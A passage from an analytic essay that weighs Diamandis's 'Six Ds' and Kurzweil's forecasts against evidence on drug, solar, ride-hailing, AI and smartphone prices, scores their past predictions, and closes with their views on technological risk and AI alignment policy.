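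The decline has since stopped. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that approvals per dollar began to recover after about 2010, partly because companies had better genetic evidence about which targets to pursue. This partly supports Diamandis, because the evidence came from digitized biology. But development is still very expensive. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the largest companies spent an average of $2.2 billion to bring a drug to market in 2024, up from $1.2 billion in 2010.

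Solar panels, by contrast, became cheap without becoming digital. Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2026) includes them among technologies ranging from DNA sequencing to nuclear power. Panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after inflation, so the price halved about every five years. The usual explanation is manufacturing experience, because the price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative installed capacity. *Economic AI*, a newsletter from the investment firm Robeco, notes that transistors, solar modules and lithium-ion batteries each became more than 99% cheaper over thirty years. Of the three, only transistors process information, so digitization is not necessary for the kind of price fall that Diamandis describes, and solar panels can reach the democratized stage while remaining physical objects.

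Ride-hailing made only the digital part of the service cheap. *Bold* says Uber "dematerialized a boatload of infrastructure" and democratized a large part of transport. The app did replace dispatchers and make cars easier to find, but most of a fare pays for a driver, a car and fuel. If matching riders with drivers and processing payments made up a quarter of the cost of a ride and became free, the ride would still cost three quarters as much as before.

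Early fares were low partly because investors subsidized them. The research firm Rakuten Intelligence found that the average American ride cost 92% more in July 2021 than in January 2018, although a shortage of drivers during the pandemic explains part of the rise. Uber did not report an annual operating profit as a public company until 2023. Removing the driver has not yet lowered prices. The price-comparison company Obi found that in San Francisco in spring 2025, a ride in a driverless Waymo cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for an Uber. Customers may be paying extra for the novelty. A driverless fleet could become much cheaper as it grows, but that would depend on the cost of cars and their upkeep as well as on software.

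### Cheaper AI and dearer phones

AI is currently the best evidence for demonetization. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. They estimate that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

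*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the study, expresses the same rate as a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023. That figure is an average over performance levels that models first reached at different times. When a model first reaches a level, the cost of matching it falls 66% a quarter, halving about every two months. Two years later, the cost falls 32% a quarter and takes more than five months to halve. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

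Buyers may see little of this. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year, which is fast but far less than 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the amount of text they process grew faster than the price per unit of text fell. The result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate by about two thirds.

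Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can still do last year's job, while Zhu's index covers models across the market. Both findings can be right if customers keep moving to better models and spend the savings on harder work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly reports that a fixed level of performance became much cheaper while the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Demonetization then applies to older AI capabilities but not to the newest ones.

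The smartphone, on which Diamandis's last three stages depend, is getting more expensive. In a 2015 talk excerpted in the World Economic Forum's *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world*, he illustrated democratization with a child in Mumbai whose phone gives access to more computing power than the head of MIT had twenty years earlier. That requires a phone the child's family can afford. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027, when such phones would make up 19% of the market, down from 42%.

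AI is the main cause. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chip as phones. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity. Memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. IDC does not expect relief before the second half of 2028.

The rise in the average price overstates how much more any one buyer will pay. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average goes up when cheap models disappear, even if the remaining models stay at the same price. The forecasts also change quickly. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave IDC's August forecast of a 16.7% fall in shipments this year, and by December the figure was 14%. A shortage of a few years does not undo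 decades of cheaper electronics, and people can keep their old phones. But for a family that needs a first phone in 2027, the loss of the $150 model matters more than the price of a benchmark score. The Six Ds do not account for one digital product becoming cheaper by using up the parts of another.

### Recognizing the deceptive stage

During the deceptive stage, a technology that will succeed looks much like one that will fail. Both perform badly, cost too much and have few customers. In hindsight, Sasson's camera fits this stage, but in 1976 many inventions that later failed would have fitted it equally well.

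*Bold* presents Quirky, a company that turned ideas from the public into household products, as a model for exponential entrepreneurs. The book cites its $79 million in funding and its two or three new products a week. Quirky filed for bankruptcy in September 2015, seven months after the book appeared.

The futurist Jamais Cascio had raised this problem in 2010, in comments published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He had not taken the courses and relied on accounts from people who had, many of them enthusiastic. These suggested that the teachers left out dead ends, bugs and failures, so students had "no meaningful way to filter the flashy from the transformative". Without the failures, he argued, students could not judge whether a forecast or its timing was plausible. He also complained that the economics lessons dealt mainly with raising money, and the policy lessons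 with staying out of the way of politics.

Wicher's post is the best answer from the school's side, and it discusses failures openly. In 1987 Wicher worked on an AI system for vetting bank loans. It was 20 times slower than a human loan officer and ran on hardware that cost nearly as much as the officer's salary. In 1993 he was at AT&T when it launched the EO Personal Communicator, a forerunner of the smartphone. It sold for $3,000, cost more than that to build, and few people bought it. Apple's iPhone came 14 years later. Blockbuster had also invested heavily in digital delivery but misjudged when it would be good enough, though speakers like to mock the video-rental chain for ignoring the internet.

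His advice is to list the processing power, memory, bandwidth and battery life a product needs, work out when all of them will be available at a price customers will pay, and run cheap experiments in the meantime. He admits that getting the timing right is "really hard". The advice is sound, and Sasson did essentially the same thing. But the calculation is what separates winners from losers, and a manager could do it without the Six Ds. The Six Ds are more useful as a reminder that a technology that performs poorly today may perform well in ten years. Acting on that reminder still takes nerve, and strategy+business' *The Race Goes to the Bold* (2015) described the attitude the book demands as "a fearlessness that borders on hubris".

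### Free products and their owners

Diamandis defines "democratized" only as affordability, though the word also suggests that power spreads along with access. Access can widen while power becomes more concentrated. Search engines are free to use, yet in August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. *Bold* quotes the journalist Chris Anderson on how profitable Google is while it gives its products away. Copying software costs almost nothing, but building the first version and the data centres behind it is expensive, which favours a few large owners. Such an owner can also start charging later, or raise prices as Uber did.

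Defenders can reply that users gain a great deal whoever owns the service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tested this in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019) by offering Americans money to give services up. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Economic statistics record almost none of that benefit. The reply holds for access, but it doesn't address who controls the services.

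The podcaster Nikola Danaylov judged the school against each of the Six Ds in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, a talk he gave at a Singularity University meetup in the Netherlands (Danaylov, 2015). He summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". The school taught in person, had hundreds of recorded lectures that it would not release, and by his account charged companies between $250,000 and $500,000 for an event, up from about $100,000. He compared it with Khan Academy and Wikipedia, which reach far more people at no charge.

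Danaylov exaggerated when he said the school offered no help to anyone who could not pay, because Google's money had made the summer programme free for students that year. After the talk was published, Rob Nail, then head of the school, rang him and said some of his points were good and some bad, without saying which.

A stronger defence is that customers paid mainly for one another's company, and nobody can copy a week with a hundred fellow executives for free. If so, part of education falls outside the chain, just as the driver and the car do in a taxi ride, and the school had no reason to hold back the lectures. MIT had by then published its course materials for free for more than a decade, and students still paid to attend.

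## Forecasts about AI and other technologies, and how they turned out

Kurzweil forecasts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He published the first date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the second in *The Singularity Is Near*, and he has kept to both.

### The argument from brain capacity

The forecast of human-level AI has three premises:

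1. The human brain performs a certain number of calculations per second, which scientists can estimate.
2. Price-performance will keep improving, so a computer that fast will become cheap at a predictable date.
3. Software as capable as the brain will follow within some years, chiefly because scientists will work out the brain's design and copy it.

Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. From his fitted curve, he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10^16. He thought even that was generous, because software models of single brain regions, such as part of the hearing system, needed far less computation than the neurons they replaced. Joseph Carlsmith, who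 reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, so Kurzweil's figure is reasonable.

Kurzweil also argued that a large error in his estimate of the brain's computation would hardly matter. If the brain needed a thousand times more computation than he assumed, the date would slip by about 9 years, and if it needed a million times more, by 17. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so a delay of 9 years requires computation to double about every 11 months, as it does on his fitted curve. With the slower, steady sixteen-month doubling that he reported in 2024, the delays would be 13 and 27 years. With the 1.7-year doubling that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, they would be 17 and 34 years.

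The date of the Singularity comes from a similar calculation. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, a few years earlier than his own curve implies. That equals ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each, roughly the whole human race. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would buy a billion such machines, so the machine intelligence added in one year would be a billion times that of all living people. This assumes that intelligence is proportional to calculations per second, which nobody has shown.

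At the recent pace, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2037, later than forecast. But the $1,000 threshold has mattered little, because AI companies run their models in data centres and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of that growth, and bigger budgets account for most of the rest.

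### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the third premise. They argued that progress in understanding the brain slows down even while computers get faster, because scientists need more specialized knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system. They called this the "complexity brake".

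According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves considered three routes to the software needed for the Singularity: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first would need a massive acceleration of science to succeed by 2045. On the second, they pointed out that one could not simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. As for the third, the AI programs of the time played chess or answered quiz questions well but could do nothing else. Allen and Greaves expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

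Kurzweil replied a week later in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He wrote that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which describe the brain. He argued that this is far too little to specify trillions of connections individually, so the brain must repeat a modest number of designs many times. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. Watson had got its knowledge from 200 million pages of ordinary text, without programmers entering each fact by hand.

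The genome argument is weaker than it looks because it limits only the length of the genetic instructions for building a brain. Short instructions can still be very hard to understand, especially when they work through the chemistry of a growing embryo.

Since then, AI has advanced by the third route. Researchers trained large neural networks on text, images and code, and used very little from brain scans. In 2001 Kurzweil expected maps of every neuron and connection in the human brain during the 2020s. In 2025 a large consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Allen and Greaves correctly predicted that brain science would progress slowly, but they were wrong to think that progress in AI depended on it.

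In 2001, Kurzweil had mentioned an approach much closer to the one researchers later took. He wrote that engineers would train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. That is a fair outline of a large language model, although he considered brain scanning the more compelling route. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s. The complexity brake applies to large language models in one respect, since researchers still cannot explain in detail how a trained network arrives at most of its answers, but they could build the networks without that understanding.

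### How 2029 looks from late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved with AI. But that same month, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met its standard for staff on any task drawn from its own work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

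Whether Kurzweil's date holds therefore depends on what "human level" means. His own criterion is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that GPT-4.5 had passed an easier version of the test. After five-minute chats, judges took it for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

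Many experts expect broader abilities to take longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, by contrast, now calls the 2029 date "so conservative", as Diamandis (2026) reports in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*. The 2029 date looks realistic for the Turing test, but for the harder milestone of outperforming professionals, Kurzweil's date is still about two decades earlier than the median expert's.

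### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. Diamandis has repeated that figure. John Rennie complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that the clearest successes were often unoriginal and that many other predictions had too many loopholes to be proved wrong.

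In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, tried to get a more independent answer. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them separately and more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of the book's statements about 2019.

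In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu (2022) graded a different sample, the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited for the 86% figure, using the version online at the time.

| Assessor | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
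| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list, various dates | 7% | not given |

Some of the disagreement comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed forecast got half marks. The predictions also depend on one another, so a single wrong assumption can make a whole group of them wrong. Luu was the only grader of that list and graded strictly, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%.

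None of the outside scores comes near Kurzweil's own 86%. But 30% or 40% may be respectable, because a specific forecast about the world ten years ahead is harder to get right by chance than a coin toss. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and a very poor judge of his own accuracy. Nobody has a good baseline for comparison, because few other people wrote down so many dated predictions.

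Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than his predictions for 2009. If his predictions always came true ten years late, the two sets should have scored about equally well, so the result counts against the popular defence that he is right but about ten years early. That defence does fit speech recognition and machine translation, which became good enough for everyday use in the late 2010s.

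### What he got right and wrong

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions were about what computers would be able to do. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. One commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but made much better predictions about software. Few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019.

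Kurzweil's forecasts did badly when they required people to adopt something. In a talk described in Kurzweil (2002), *Accelerating Intelligence*, he said that computers would disappear by 2009, that glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina, and that visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world. Wireless internet spread as he expected, but people used it on phones. Armstrong's volunteers unanimously judged five of the predictions for 2019 false, all of them about virtual presence or touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images.

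Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 and became true for a while in 2020, because of the pandemic. Most classes and meetings could have moved online years earlier, but people preferred to meet in person, and price-performance curves don't measure such preferences.

His medical forecasts failed for another reason. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking with age. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide rise coming from poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy went from about 77 in 2001 to 79 in 2024, roughly a month a year. By 2016 Kurzweil had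 moved the turning point to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline of 2011.

Kurzweil's economic forecasts were even less accurate. In January 2001, as the dot-com bubble was collapsing, he wrote that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth, that recessions would be shallow and short, and that the underlying rate of economic growth would double about every decade. At that pace, the 3.5% annual growth he mentions would have reached 14% by 2021. The American economy has instead grown by about 2% a year since 2001 and went through its worst recession since the 1930s. The S&P 500 share index took twenty years to triple.

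Luu blames Kurzweil's method of applying one big idea to every field, whereas the forecasters with better records knew their own field in depth and learned from their mistakes. Luu picked those better forecasters from memory, which weakens the comparison. Still, the explanation fits Kurzweil's results, since he did best in computing and pattern recognition, where he had spent his career.

### Diamandis's eight predictions for 2025

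In May 2015 Diamandis published *The World in 2025*, a short list of predictions, on Singularity Hub, the university's news site. The predictions have a clear deadline, but some are too vague to score.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | About 1.8 × 10^14, counting 8-bit operations | False |
| More than 100 billion connected devices, with a trillion sensors | About 21 billion devices | False |
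| "Perfect knowledge": anyone can find out anything, anywhere, from sensor data | AI systems answer most general questions, but no such sensor network exists | Partly true |
| All 8 billion people online, up from 3 billion | About 6 billion online | Partly true |
| New businesses crush existing healthcare institutions; robots operate alone for pennies on the dollar; patients regrow organs | US health spending reached $5.3 trillion in 2024; over 100,000 Americans were waiting for a transplant | False |
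| Stylish eyewear replaces the screens of phones, computers and televisions | Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold about 7 million smart glasses; manufacturers shipped over 1.2 billion smartphones | False |
| AI assistants resemble JARVIS, the butler-like program in the *Iron Man* films | Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI assistants every week | Largely true |
| Blockchain, the shared ledger behind bitcoin, is as important as the internet | He named no measurable outcome | Cannot be scored |

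Diamandis's best prediction was about AI. In 2015, when voice assistants could do little more than set timers and look up the weather, he expected them to understand and answer far more within a decade. This main claim was right, but he went too far in expecting people to routinely let an AI listen to all their conversations.

Diamandis's AI prediction came true even though the first prediction on his list, that $1,000 would buy a computer with the processing power of a brain, was off by a factor of more than fifty. That computer was supposed to make the AI possible, so this is further evidence that the timing of AI does not depend closely on how much computing power $1,000 buys. The healthcare prediction went wrong much as Kurzweil's medical forecasts did. Sequencing and machine learning improved quickly, but hospitals, insurers and regulators did not become cheaper or disappear as a result.

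### How the founders treated danger

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves uncontrollably. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil often appeared opposite Joy on panels, but defended his claim that such things were feasible. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress at the rate of the time would take only 25 years. Those 25 years have passed, and nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine.

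Kurzweil opposed relinquishing whole fields of technology. He argued that doing so would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He accepted narrow limits, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also liked the idea of making nanomachines fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server.

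His main precedent was the computer virus. Defences had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers, and he thought people would work much harder to defend themselves against something lethal. But security engineers learn from thousands of outbreaks that do limited harm. A lethal replicator might do so much damage the first time that no one could learn from it.

He gave far less attention to the possibility that AI might pursue aims of its own. He expected people to merge with it, and wrote that superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to those who did not. In a 2009 conference talk covered by The New Atlantis (2009), he said that if everything was going to hell, exponentially growing technologies would save us.

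Diamandis's books have the same emphasis, and the Washington Post complained that *Bold* overlooked risks. In *Technologies of Transcendence at Singularity University* (2016), Margarita Boenig-Liptsin and J. Benjamin Hurlbut made the broader charge that the school presented the technological future as settled, leaving the public to adapt to it. Nail's view that human intention decides the outcome partly answers this criticism, but a course that starts with exponential curves and ends with corporate strategy teaches people much more about preparing for a future than about debating whether they want it.

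Diamandis's tone changed in 2026. In August, he wrote in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (Diamandis, 2026) that the public was not wrong to distrust technology companies, and endorsed a reader's advice to show results in health, housing, education and the cost of living. In November, he said that AI companies should "pace the frontier", meaning deliberately slow progress without stopping it. He backs a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that all leading laboratories track the same measure of training progress and agree on limits not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also likes Elon Musk's idea that rival laboratories test each other's models before release.

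This is a departure for a man whose school taught that exponential trends do not pause, because it means accepting that companies can choose how fast to go and that going too fast is dangerous. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide". A company that paused alone would still face that problem, so both proposals involve all the leading laboratories.

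Diamandis still believes in abundance, though. Harari had argued that companies hope to create gods and keep them as slaves, and that abundance would go either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis replies that a superintelligence can have its own interests and still care for people, as a mother cares for an infant, and that an AI wanting more energy has every reason to help us build fusion power. The first claim describes a possibility, but achieving it requires solving alignment, the still unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The second claim doesn't follow, because an AI that wants energy has a reason to build power stations but not necessarily to share the electricity. Data centres already compete with phone makers for memory chips, to the disadvantage of people who buy cheap phones.

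Diamandis also warns that fear narrows people's thinking, and that a society that focuses on disaster will move towards it. More practically, he demands that every leading laboratory publish, each quarter, the share of its computing power it uses for alignment. He cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% to alignment. His demand is reasonable, because OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received that much.
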